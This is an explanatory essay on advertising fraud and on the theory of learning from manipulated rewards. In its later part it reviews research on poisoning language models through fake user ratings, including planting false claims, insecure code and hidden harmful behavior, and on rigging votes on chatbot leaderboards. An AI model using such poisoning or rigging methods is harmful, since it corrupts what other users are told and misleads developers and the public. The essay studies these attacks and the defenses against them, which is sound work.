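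Late events also give a faker more time. If sales come two months after the click, the bidder can't learn much from a new site's lack of sales for the first two months, so it has to rely on its starting estimate.

The 2025 tests from Haus give a rough idea of how much revenue advertisers lose by training campaigns on events more common than purchases. Campaigns that trained on steps such as adding a product to a cart earned 14% less added online revenue per dollar than campaigns that trained on purchases or revenue. For brands with fewer than 5,000 purchases a week, the difference was only 5%, which fits the idea that frequent events help most when sales are scarce. But the campaigns trained on earlier steps spent 85% less per day, and Haus did not measure how many of those steps were fake.

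Google's two guides tell advertisers to bid on a single stage of the customer's path. Marvin describes a newer product, journey-aware bidding, that learns from every stage. It could give the kitchen company frequent data from forms while keeping some of the reliability of sales data. But it also puts forms, including any fake ones, back into the learning data. Whether the fake ones do harm will depend on how quickly the software discounts forms that never lead to a sale, and Marvin reports no test of that.

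### When faking pays

Someone who fakes events for money will make a profit if:

p × s > c

Here p is the payment per event, s is the chance that a fake escapes detection, and c is the cost of making one. Faking is profitable when s is greater than c/p. The table uses the earlier bidder, which pays 4 cents a click because 2% of clicks produce a $2 conversion, and assumes that one form in 20 leads to a sale. The costs of faking are invented for illustration.

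| What the advertiser pays for | Payment | How the forger earns it | Cost of each fake | Faking pays if more than this share escapes detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | $0.04 | Click software | $0.001 | 2.5% |
| Forms | $2 | Invented details, typed in by hand | $0.20 | 10% |
| Sales | $40 | A stolen card | $15 | 37.5% |
| Sales | $40 | 1,000 planted clicks, one of which precedes a genuine sale | $1 | 2.5% |

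Paying per action instead of per click makes fraud harder but often doesn't stop it. If one click in 50 leads to a completed form, an advertiser can pay 50 times as much for a form as for a click. If a fake form also costs 200 times as much to produce as a fake click, the forger's margin shrinks, but forgery stays profitable unless the advertiser catches nine out of ten fake forms. Fraud therefore moves from clicks to installs and forms, which pay more and which software or cheap labor can still produce.

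*Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2008) gives the higher cost of faking a sale as an advantage of paying per action, but notes that a sale can still be faked with a stolen card. A bigger exception is taking credit for customers the ads didn't bring in, as Uber alleged its networks did, because the forger collects the full payment for little more than the price of some clicks.

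Payment per action also lets advertisers cheat. Both sides can see a click, but only the advertiser sees whether a sale followed, so it can report fewer sales and pay less. Nazerzadeh and colleagues designed an auction to prevent this. It occasionally gives a random advertiser a free ad slot to learn what the slot is worth to them, and otherwise gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest estimated value. The winner pays for earlier slots according to estimates that improve over time. An advertiser who understates its sales loses future slots, and Nazerzadeh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gain from lying becomes negligible in the long run. Their auction does not address fake sales by publishers.

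Google now charges per lead in one part of its business. *Google's Pay-Per-Lead Performance Max Is Not the B2B Fix*, an article by the marketing agency TechWyse, explains that some US local service firms began moving to pay-per-lead campaigns in August 2026. These firms pay only for calls, messages and bookings that Google judges valid, so Google loses revenue when it rejects a lead. The ads appear only on Google's search pages and maps, so no outside site can earn a share of the revenue by faking leads. Ordinary Performance Max campaigns still charge for clicks.

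For a site that sells clicks and submits fake forms to raise the price of those clicks, p is roughly the advertiser's target cost. If the bidder learns only from confirmed sales, fake forms no longer raise the price, so p falls to zero even if nobody catches the forger. Form checks, such as asking people to confirm their request by email, increase c instead.

### Paying later

Many advertisers pay affiliates a commission for sending them customers. In *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*, Edelman observes that when a merchant catches an affiliate cheating, it usually withholds only the current month's pay. The affiliate keeps its earlier payments, so it has little to lose by cheating. Edelman proposes paying all affiliates later, with a bonus to compensate honest ones for the wait.

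Delaying payment gives the merchant more time to catch a cheat and more money to withhold. In Edelman's illustration, a merchant has a 50% chance of catching a cheat within one month and an 80% chance within three. Suppose the cheat spends $300 on traffic to earn $1,000 in the first month. If the merchant pays after one month, the cheat's expected income is $500, which more than covers the traffic. If the merchant pays after three months, the expected income falls to $200 and the cheat loses money. But if the traffic had cost only $100, cheating would still be profitable with the longer delay. Edelman acknowledges that cheats with unusually high margins are hard to deter, and these would include operators like those behind 3ve, who paid almost nothing for an extra visit.

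Edelman estimated in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (2009) that by delaying payments to affiliates, a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of its fraud without reducing its profit. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* gives the required delay as two to four months. The 71% comes from a model of one network, which did not try the delay.

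Affiliate programs in 2008 often paid quickly instead of delaying payment as a safeguard. Edelman's list includes Amazon, which paid about 60 days after the end of the month, and LinkShare, which paid weekly. Clickbooth normally paid monthly but switched to weekly payment for affiliates who earned more than $5,000 a week, so a cheat who faked enough sales would have been paid sooner. Edelman would reserve quick payment for affiliates who have earned the merchant's trust.

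Networks can also change how much they pay. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* models an ad network that sets both its fraud detector and its payments to publishers. Under the condition above, a higher payment makes each fake more valuable, so the network needs a stricter detector to keep fraud unprofitable.

Refunding the advertiser affects the forger only if someone also takes the money back from them. When a platform refunds a fake click after paying the publisher, the platform bears the loss and the publisher keeps the profit, so the platform has a reason to look for fakes before it pays. According to Edelman, Google's publisher rules in 2008 allowed it to withhold money only from the date an investigation began, so a publisher kept whatever it had earned before then.

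A merchant that catches a cheat in the third month can still withhold payment, but its automated bidder may have been learning from the faked rewards until then.

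## What has been proved about learning from manipulated rewards

Filters, refunds and late payments all leave a period in which the bidder learns from undetected fakes. Computer scientists have tried to prove how much damage these fakes can do and whether a better learning rule can limit it. A proof covers every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has tried yet, but it rests on assumptions about the attacker, some of which don't fit a site owner whom the bidder is paying.

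### When a fake click lowers the next price

An early result, from 2005, concerns platforms that charge advertisers by the click. Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, in *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*, analyze a platform that auctions a single ad slot. The platform estimates each ad's click rate λ, the chance that a person who sees the ad will click on it, and multiplies it by the advertiser's bid per click, b. The ad with the highest product gets the slot. The winner pays only if someone clicks, and the price of the click is

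λ₂b₂ / λ₁ = p / λ₁

where λ₁ is the winner's estimated click rate and p is the runner-up's product, λ₂b₂.

If p is 1 cent and the winner's estimated click rate is 2%, a click costs 50 cents. A fake click costs the advertiser that 50 cents immediately, but it also raises the estimated click rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. At an estimate of 4%, a click would cost 25 cents. Whether the later savings make up for the immediate loss depends on how the platform estimates the rate.

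They match exactly if the estimate is one divided by the number of impressions since the last click, including the impression that produced the new click. The price of a click is then p times that number. Suppose the clicks fall on impressions k₁, k₂ and so on up to kₘ, with the count starting from zero. The advertiser pays

p·k₁ + p·(k₂ − k₁) + … + p·(kₘ − kₘ₋₁) = p·kₘ

because everything except the last term cancels. The advertiser has paid p for each impression up to the last click, whoever did the clicking. With p at 1 cent and genuine clicks on the fourth and tenth impressions, it pays 4 cents and then 6. If a bot also clicks on the seventh, it pays 4, 3 and 3, which is still 10 cents. The most a fake click can do is bring forward the charge for impressions the advertiser had not yet paid for.

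An estimate based on one gap between clicks would vary too much to be useful, but Immorlica and colleagues prove the result for a much larger family of estimates, which they call click-based. These estimates average over past impressions, giving each one a weight δ(j) that depends only on j, the number of clicks since that impression. The weights must shrink as j grows, fast enough for the sum of j·δ(j) to be finite. A platform could, for example, count the impressions since the hundredth most recent click and divide 100 by that count. Over n impressions, the attacker may insert fake ones amounting to any fixed fraction of n, click on whichever of them it likes, and even know all the genuine clicks in advance. The advertiser's expected average payment per impression still exceeds what it would have been without fraud only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

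The proof divides the price of each click among the impressions before it, in proportion to their weights. The shares assigned to any one impression add up to at most p, however many clicks follow it. Impressions from before the attack can add a further charge, but that charge has a fixed limit, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero in the long run.

A more familiar estimate, the share of the last 1,000 impressions that led to a click, doesn't have this protection. An attacker can click on all its fake impressions during one stretch of 1,000 and on none during the next, and keep alternating. Its clicks begin while the estimate is still low from the quiet stretch, so they are expensive. By the time the estimate has risen and clicks are cheap, the attacker has stopped. For a fraction ε of fake impressions and a genuine click rate λ, the average payment per impression is approximately

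p × (1/2 + 1/α) × ln(1 + α), with α = ε / ((1 − ε)λ)

which is always more than p. If one impression in ten is fake and 2% of genuine viewers click, the advertiser pays about 28% more.

The theorem's counterpart for platforms that charge per sale is that an advertiser can't lower its average payment by hiding sales. Nazerzadeh and colleagues designed their auction to prevent this form of cheating.

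The protection covers fake clicks but not fake impressions, each of which still costs the advertiser p, as it would if the platform charged by the impression. Fraud does become more laborious, because at $1 a click and a click rate of 1%, running up a bill of $1 million takes 100 million fake impressions instead of a million fake clicks. The theorem also assumes that the same ad keeps winning and that p stays the same. Fake conversions break the assumption about p if they lead several automated bidders to value a site's clicks more highly, because the runner-up's higher bid then raises p.

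### How little it takes to steer a learner

A bidder also has to choose which sites to buy from. Researchers usually model this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. For a bidder, the options are sites and the reward is a conversion.

The standard measure of a learner's mistakes is its regret, the expected reward it lost by not picking the best option every time:

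R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(iₜ))

Here T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ(iₜ) is the average reward of the option picked in round t. Suppose an honest site and a forger's site charge the same price per click, and real customers make up 4% of the honest site's clicks and 2% of the forger's. The gap Δ is 0.02, so a bidder that buys 1,000 clicks from the forger's site has a regret of 20 customers. If a learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to T. When nobody interferes, good learners keep regret to a multiple of log T, so the share of their choices that are mistakes shrinks toward zero.

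Two simple learners achieve this. ε-greedy picks the option with the best average reward so far, except for occasional random picks that become rarer over time. UCB (for "upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the learner has tried less.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how easily an attacker can steer both of them. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. Its goal is to keep the learner picking one inferior option, the target. Whenever the learner tries another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average safely below the target's. The learner then has little reason to try that option again, so the attacker seldom has to act. Over T rounds, the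 total change to the rewards grows only in proportion to log T, yet the learner picks the target almost every time.

In one simulation, ε-greedy picked the inferior option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds when attacked and in 6 when not. UCB picked it in all but two of 10 million rounds when attacked and in 156 when not. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack on UCB that changes the rewards even less, by a total that grows like the square root of log T, where T is the number of rounds, and proves that no attack can succeed with much less.

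A dishonest site owner would have trouble copying this attack, which works by lowering the recorded rewards of every other option. The owner has no access to the conversions that other sites produce. It could lower those sites' conversion rates by sending bots to click on their ads and buy nothing. But a click can't produce fewer than zero conversions, whereas Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward.

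The owner can more easily add fakes to its own record. In a footnote, Jun and colleagues call this strategy inefficient. The attacker would have to raise the reward nearly every time the learner picked the target, so the total manipulation would grow in proportion to T instead of log T. That is a good reason to avoid the strategy if the attack brings in no money.

### Learners that tolerate a corruption budget

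Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, aimed to design learners whose performance degrades gradually under attack, and they cite click fraud as a motive. In their example, a bot repeatedly runs searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it, which makes the ad's click rate look low and helps a competitor.

The corruption budget C limits the total size of an attack. This total is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. If the rewards are conversions, each worth 0 or 1, the attacker can falsify results in at most C rounds. The attacker knows how likely the learner is to pick each option but must change the rewards before the learner picks.

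The analysis starts with a learner that tries every option in turn and permanently drops any option whose average is clearly worse than another's. The learner makes most of its decisions early, so an attacker can get the best option dropped by falsifying a number of early results proportional to log T. Requiring stronger evidence before dropping an option would help, but the learner would have to know C to decide how much to require. It would also learn more slowly even without an attack.

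Lykouris and colleagues avoid both problems by running many copies of this learner in layers. In each round the algorithm picks one layer at random, and each layer runs about half as often as the one before it, so the tenth runs in about one round out of 1,024. Because an attacker can't know when that layer will run, it will receive only about one of every 1,000 falsified results on average. The layers that run often learn quickly but are easily misled, while those that run rarely learn slowly from nearly clean data. When a slow layer drops an option, all the faster layers must drop it too. A misled layer can therefore keep buying from a bad site only until a slower layer has collected enough evidence to drop that site.

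The attack adds at most K × C × Σ(1/Δ) to the regret, ignoring constants and logarithms, where K is the number of options and the sum covers every option except the best. The algorithm does not need to know C. The bound is weak for ad data because conversion rates differ by only one or two percentage points, so each 1/Δ is 100 or 50.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the added regret to about K × C, with no division by the gaps. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods that grow longer. In each period it tries an option roughly 1/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap it estimated in the period before. An option that looks bad is tried less often but never dropped, so it can recover from faked rewards. Old fakes gradually lose their influence because each period uses data only from the previous one.

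*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to ranked lists, such as search results, where a user reads from the top and clicks on the first appealing item. Its algorithm divides each item's records into blocks and notes whether clicks or non-clicks form the majority in each. It then calculates the click rate that would produce that share of majorities. A small number of fakes can change the majority in only a few blocks. Corruption again adds about K × C to the regret, and without corruption the algorithm matches the best possible rate of learning. In tests with data from Yelp, MovieLens and LastFM, its regret after 40,000 rounds was about 92% lower than that of an earlier robust method.

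Majorities may suit restaurant listings better than ads. If 2% of clicks lead to a conversion, most of the clicks in a block of five will convert only about once in 13,000 blocks, so an estimate based on majorities would have very little information to use.

Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both assume an attacker who must act before knowing the learner's choice. A website owner has an advantage over that attacker because it can wait for a click before deciding whether to fake a conversion. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who act after the choice. Selecting layers at random no longer hides anything from such an attacker. Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove that the attacker can inflict regret of order K × C on any learner. Their algorithm limits the added regret to about K × C² when the learner doesn't know C.

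The table applies the three bounds to an example with ten sites. The best site's conversion rate is 2 percentage points higher than that of the other nine, and the attacker falsifies 100 results. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so its figures are useful mainly for comparing the bounds with one another.

| Algorithm | When the attacker acts | Added regret | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
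| Lykouris and colleagues | Before the choice | K × C × Σ(1/Δ) | 450,000 conversions |
| Gupta and colleagues | Before the choice | K × C | 1,000 conversions |
| Wang and colleagues | After the choice | K × C² | 100,000 conversions |

A bidder that bought a million clicks, all from an inferior site, would lose 20,000 conversions. Of the three bounds, only the one from Gupta and colleagues is below that figure and therefore limits the loss.

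Wang and colleagues also adapt an earlier result that suggests fast learners are easy to attack. If a learner's regret without an attack is R, an attacker who sees its choices can make it fail in a constant share of rounds by falsifying about R results. This is because a learner that explores less produces fewer honest results that the attacker has to falsify. A learner with a normal regret of about √T over T rounds could fail after about 1,000 falsified results in a million rounds. Like the attack by Jun and colleagues, this one requires access to the best option's rewards, which a dishonest site owner normally lacks.

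### When the bidder pays for the corruption

Every guarantee so far weakens as C grows, so the source of the attacker's budget matters. The bidder in the earlier example ended up paying as much as $20 for 100 clicks from a site that faked 8 conversions among them. If the fakes are forms that cost 20 cents each, the site's owner needs $1.60 to fake 8 more and can take it from that $20, though intermediaries also take a share. The owner can continue for as long as the bidder keeps buying, and the number of fakes grows in proportion to the bidder's spending.

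The guarantees are then empty. This is an inference from the bounds, and it takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the bidder buys N clicks from the forger's site. Each click loses Δ real customers compared with the honest site, so the regret is Δ × N. If the forger adds f fake conversions per click, the corruption is C = f × N. The best of the bounds, K × C, then guarantees only that

Δ × N ≤ K × f × N

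and N cancels. The forger has to choose f larger than Δ, or its site will still look worse than the honest one. With two or more sites, the inequality is therefore true whatever N is, and it places no limit on how many clicks the bidder buys from the forger.

On the honest site, 4% of clicks bring real customers, compared with 2% on the forger's, and the forger adds 8 fakes per 100 clicks. A bidder that buys a million clicks from the forger gets 20,000 fewer real customers than it would have from the honest site. It also receives 80,000 fakes, so with two sites the bound allows a loss of 160,000, eight times the actual loss. Buying a tenth as many clicks divides these totals by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

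If the bidder sees only recorded conversions, it can't perform well in this case, although an algorithm sometimes can when its bound guarantees nothing. The bidder's log shows a 4% conversion rate on one site and 10% on the other, just as it would if the second site were honest and excellent. A good learner has to buy nearly everything from an excellent site, so with the same log it will also buy nearly everything from the forger.

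Lykouris and colleagues give a simple example of an unavoidable loss. One option always pays and the other never does, but for the first C rounds the attacker makes them look identical. The learner can only guess, so it loses C/2 real rewards on average, whatever algorithm it uses. If C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does this loss.

The guarantees better fit an attacker with a fixed budget. An advertiser that wants to mislead a competitor's automated bidder has to pay for the bots, and a successful attack doesn't replenish its budget. It may be able to buy many fake clicks, but over a long campaign their number becomes small compared with the number of honest clicks.

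Filters help against the self-funding attacker if they remove a large enough proportion of the fakes. Catching nine in ten would leave 0.8 fakes per 100 clicks, and the forger's site would appear to convert at 2.8%, below the honest site's 4%. An ordinary learner would then correctly choose the honest site. The forger could respond by faking 30 conversions per 100 clicks instead of 8, which would raise its apparent rate to 5%. Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost of a fake, as in the earlier calculation of when faking is profitable.

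### Sellers who adapt to the rule

A corruption budget describes what an attacker can do, but not the attacker's goals. In another group of results, researchers model sellers as self-interested and look for rules that make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study sellers who exaggerate. In their "strategic click-bandit," each seller has a fixed quality μ, the average reward once someone has clicked, and chooses its own click rate s by writing a more or less tempting description. The seller wants as many clicks as possible. The platform wants descriptions that match the quality, which one of their examples expresses as

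u(s, μ) = s·μ − w·(s − μ)²

where w is the weight the platform gives to accuracy. With w = 5 and a quality of 0.8, the platform does best at a click rate of 0.88, where u is 0.672. At a click rate of 1 it gets only 0.6.

They prove that finding the best seller isn't enough. If the platform knows every seller's quality and always picks the highest, the best seller will be picked whatever it does, so it raises its click rate to 1. In this example, the platform then loses 0.072 in every round. Picking the seller with the highest u doesn't solve the problem, because the best seller can exaggerate until the platform barely prefers it to the next one.

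Their algorithm, UCB-S, estimates each seller's quality and click rate, with margins of error, and permanently drops a seller once its click rate is clearly wrong for its quality. The sellers know this rule in advance, so the threat of removal can deter them from manipulating their click rates. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no seller can gain by changing only its own click rate, the best sellers stay within about √(K/T) of the click rate the platform wants, ignoring logarithms. These sellers have the most clicks to lose, and the platform measures them most precisely. Regret grows only like √(KT), and no rule can do much better in general.

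In simulations with four sellers who adjusted their click rates step by step, the best seller settled close to the platform's preferred rate under UCB-S, while all four sellers kept their rates near 1 under ordinary UCB. UCB-S did worse than UCB at first because it kept dropping sellers who had not yet learned to respond to the threat of being dropped.

Clickbait produces real clicks from people who are then disappointed, so this model does not cover forged events. The algorithm needs accurate data on what happens after a click, and a site that fakes conversions corrupts that data. A permanent ban is also a weaker threat to a site owner who can easily return under another name, as the operators of machine-written sites can.

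### Reports that decide who gets credit

Incentives also matter in last-click attribution, where credit for a sale depends on the recorded time of each click. Measurement firms used to record that time by routing the visitor through their own servers. An, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Last-Click* that many systems now send the visitor directly to the advertiser's page or an app store, and the ad platform reports the click separately. The advertiser then has to trust the click time the platform reports.

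Suppose a customer clicks an ad on one platform at 10:40 and an ad on another at 10:50, and buys at 11:00. The second platform deserves the credit under the last-click rule. But if the first platform waits 15 minutes before reporting its click, the report arrives at 10:55 and the first platform gets the credit instead. If it waits 25 minutes, the report arrives after the purchase and the platform gets no credit. No platform knows when the customer will buy, so each has to weigh the chance of looking more recent against the risk of reporting too late.

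An and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not always a platform's best choice under this rule. They then calculate how often the credit goes to the right platform once each has chosen its best delay. The frequency can be as low as (2 − √2)², or about 34%, with two platforms whose customers behave alike, and arbitrarily close to zero with two platforms that differ.

A rule makes honesty the best policy, whatever the other platforms do, only if reporting later never increases a platform's credit. Their Peer-Validated Mechanism meets this condition by ignoring the time in a platform's own report, as long as it arrives before the purchase. The platform's credit depends on what the others report. With two similar platforms, each gets credit if the other's click is older than the median, the age that half of such clicks exceed. Four cases are equally likely:

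- Both clicks are older than the median, and both platforms get full credit.
- Only the first platform's click is older, so the second platform gets the credit, correctly.
- Only the second platform's click is older, so the first platform gets the credit, correctly.
- Both clicks are more recent than the median, and neither platform gets any credit.

The platform with the true last click gets credit 75% of the time. When two platforms differ, it gets credit at least 19/27 of the time, or about 70%. The advertiser pays twice for some sales and nothing for others, but on average pays once per sale. An and colleagues prove that no other rule that rewards honesty does better when the platforms are alike.

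The last-click rule usually does better than its worst case. In simulations based on records from four ad platforms, the new mechanism raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points for two similar platforms and by 30 points for five.

The proof covers late reports of genuine clicks. An and colleagues explicitly exclude fabricated clicks, such as the click flooding that Uber alleged, although a variant of their mechanism handles a platform that reports the same click repeatedly. Excluding fabricated clicks looks like a serious gap because a platform's credit doesn't depend on the content of its own report. A made-up click would therefore earn credit as often as a genuine one, about half the time with two similar platforms. The mechanism also assumes that the last click deserves the credit, so it can credit a platform for a sale that would have happened anyway.

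### Feedback the forger can't reach

In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can do well against every possible corruption. Like the argument about the self-funding forger, their proof relies on two situations that produce the same log. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. For every world with a true reward of ṙ, they construct a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − ṙ and the corruption is changed so that the learner observes the same rewards in both.

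The learner can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in each. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per round, so any gain in one is a loss in the other. Every learner's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible learner. An advertiser with two suspicious sites has the same difficulty if it can't rule out either that only the first site's conversions are real or that only the second's are.

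Knowing that most sites are honest may not be enough for a learner to avoid large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where at most two states are corrupt, good rewards are plentiful and the learner can move freely. In advertising, each state would be a site. One learner maximizes observed reward, while another knows about the possible corruption and tries to infer the true reward. With n states at risk, both can lose 1 − 1/n per round in the long run, or 0.9 with ten sites. The second learner does no better because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt and ends up preferring one that is.

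A learner can reduce its losses to forgers by picking at random among all the options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. If 100 sites look good and three of them are forged, it would send about 3% of its purchases to forgers, while a learner that always chose the highest score might send them all of its purchases. Everitt and colleagues find that this method, called quantilization, is more robust when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. A forger who can open new sites cheaply would weaken that protection.

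Ordinary learners are vulnerable to corrupt rewards because they find out about a state's reward only by visiting that state. A corrupt state is therefore the only source of evidence about itself, and nothing contradicts its inflated reward. With "decoupled" feedback, the learner can also observe a state's reward from somewhere else.

A small example from the paper shows the difference decoupled feedback makes. There are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. A learner with decoupled feedback can observe both states' rewards from each state. If it gets 0 and 1 from both states, those must be the true values, because the same false value could come from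 both only if both were corrupt.

Under the general theorem, a learner can find a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places of which at most q are corrupt. For example, if two of five places are corrupt, a majority vote still always gives the right answer. If every state meets one of these conditions and the learner can always get from any state to any other, it can identify all the true rewards in a finite expected time. If it then maximizes true reward, its average regret per round falls to zero.

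For an advertiser, the safe place could be a holdout test or its own record of completed sales, provided the site can't alter either. In the earlier comparison, the forger's site appeared to convert 10% of clicks. If the advertiser's accounts show that only 2% of clicks produced paying customers, the advertiser can tell apart the two situations that looked identical in the bidder's log, and the forger can't change the accounts by spending more on fakes.

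A majority vote is harder to use against ad fraud. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the learner observes from, as with a faulty sensor, and that the other observers are accurate. A forger who submits a fake form corrupts the event itself, so three measurement firms that each count the form will agree on the wrong result.

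## Language models trained on feedback that outsiders can fake

Chatbots also learn from feedback that outsiders produce. A ChatGPT user can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a Meta AI user can add a heart. OpenAI and Meta have trained models on such reactions, so someone who rates answers dishonestly might change what a chatbot tells other users. Researchers have produced this effect in the laboratory, but the best-documented failures in commercial chatbots came from genuine ratings.

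### From a rating to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training procedure, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the model is updated to make high-scoring responses more likely.

People can't rate every response a model writes in training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Meta's social chatbots use a common version of this method, according to Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*. A rater compares two responses, A and B, and the reward model learns a score r for each such that

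P(rater prefers A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater prefers A, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, so a dishonest choice affects them just as an honest one does. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ratings.

### One user's ratings

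*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could plant a false claim in a model by writing prompts and rating the answers. The study used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. In the main experiments, the simulated attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, approving answers that contained the false claim. The other 1,800 came from a public set of ordinary ratings.

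| What the attacker promoted | Chosen when the model had to pick one of two answers | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | Little or no change |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Little or no change |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% after |

The false claims mostly appeared when the model had to choose between two answers. When asked an open question, it usually answered as it would have before the poisoning. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of open-ended answers repeated the falsehood. Insecure code was easier to train into the model, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more common.

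Adding honest ratings did little to reduce the effect of the fake ones. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings were about other subjects and so didn't contradict the fake ones. An automated bidder has the same weakness, since honest conversions on other sites don't correct its estimate for the forger's site.

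The training method made a large difference. The figure for the made-up animal was 51% to 65% with the first method and 11% with the second, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable.

The researchers gave the learner examples they knew were fake and compared its behavior before and after. The evidence on ad bidders includes no such test. But the researchers did not test a commercial chatbot, whose developer may filter out suspicious ratings before training.

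### How many fakes it takes

Earlier experiments often let the attacker do more, such as write the responses as well as rate them. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in eight scenarios and found that the effect of poisoned preference data grew with the logarithm of its share. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. If the dataset's size is fixed, the share and number of fakes rise together, so the logarithmic relationship can be consistent with Hillel and colleagues' finding that the number matters most.

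Estimates of how much bad feedback it takes to damage a model vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment that planted harmful hidden behavior with 0.5% poisoned data, and another that manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the preference labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reversed labels at random, and had to reverse 16% of them for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The studies measured different kinds of damage, but they suggest that a careful attacker needs far fewer bad labels to do damage than careless raters would. The random errors were also hard to notice, because the usual accuracy measure changed much less than the gap in scores.

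The lowest figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do, because it depends on reversing other people's choices. A user can add ratings but can't edit anyone else's, just as a dishonest site owner can't alter other sites' conversions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who only adds examples may need many of them to mislead training on a fixed dataset. It also cites a 2026 attack that reverses a small, chosen subset of existing labels. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the results of both kinds of attack are harder to control than in a bandit problem, because a choice between two answers affects the trained model less directly than a change to a numerical reward.

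Many of these experiments also assume that the attacker can access the data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, calls access to the paid raters a premise, "not a verifiable fact."

### Rigged votes on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by popular vote. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high rank can bring a developer publicity, investment and revenue.

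Hiding the models' names offers limited protection against dishonest votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognize a chosen model from its answers more than 95% of the time. In its simulation, 696 dishonest votes moved the second-ranked model to first place. The attacker would have needed about 45,000 prompts to cast them, or 65 per vote, because the chosen model rarely came up.

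Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a more efficient approach in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The models' scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can help the one the attacker wants to promote. In simulations that started from 1.7 million real votes, adding a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. A demonstration with about 27,000 new votes raised one model by 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting.

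Fleisig and colleagues ran similar simulations on a public set of 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Rigged votes equal to about 10% of the total raised some models by as many as 20 places. Combining them with manipulation of the choice of prompts and the submission of extra models raised a model by up to 45 places. Large jumps would be hard to achieve on a busy site, since 10% of 1.7 million votes is 170,000. But gains of two or three places took less than 2%, and scores at the top of a leaderboard can be very close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked highest.

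All of these results come from simulations. Both research groups behind the 2025 vote-rigging studies warned Chatbot Arena in 2024. In a note to one of the papers, the site said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. It already limited how often people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot check. The researchers who worked with the site estimate that these defenses substantially raise the cost of an attack.

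People with no connection to a developer can also profit from its rank. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists a 2025 betting market, with $447,000 in trading, that paid out according to Chatbot Arena scores. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a similar market for the end of 2026. Castle, which sells bot detection, reports no rigged bet on a chatbot but describes a suspicious case in music. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart, and a betting market paid out before Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. The timing resembles an affiliate program that pays before checking for fraud, though nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams.

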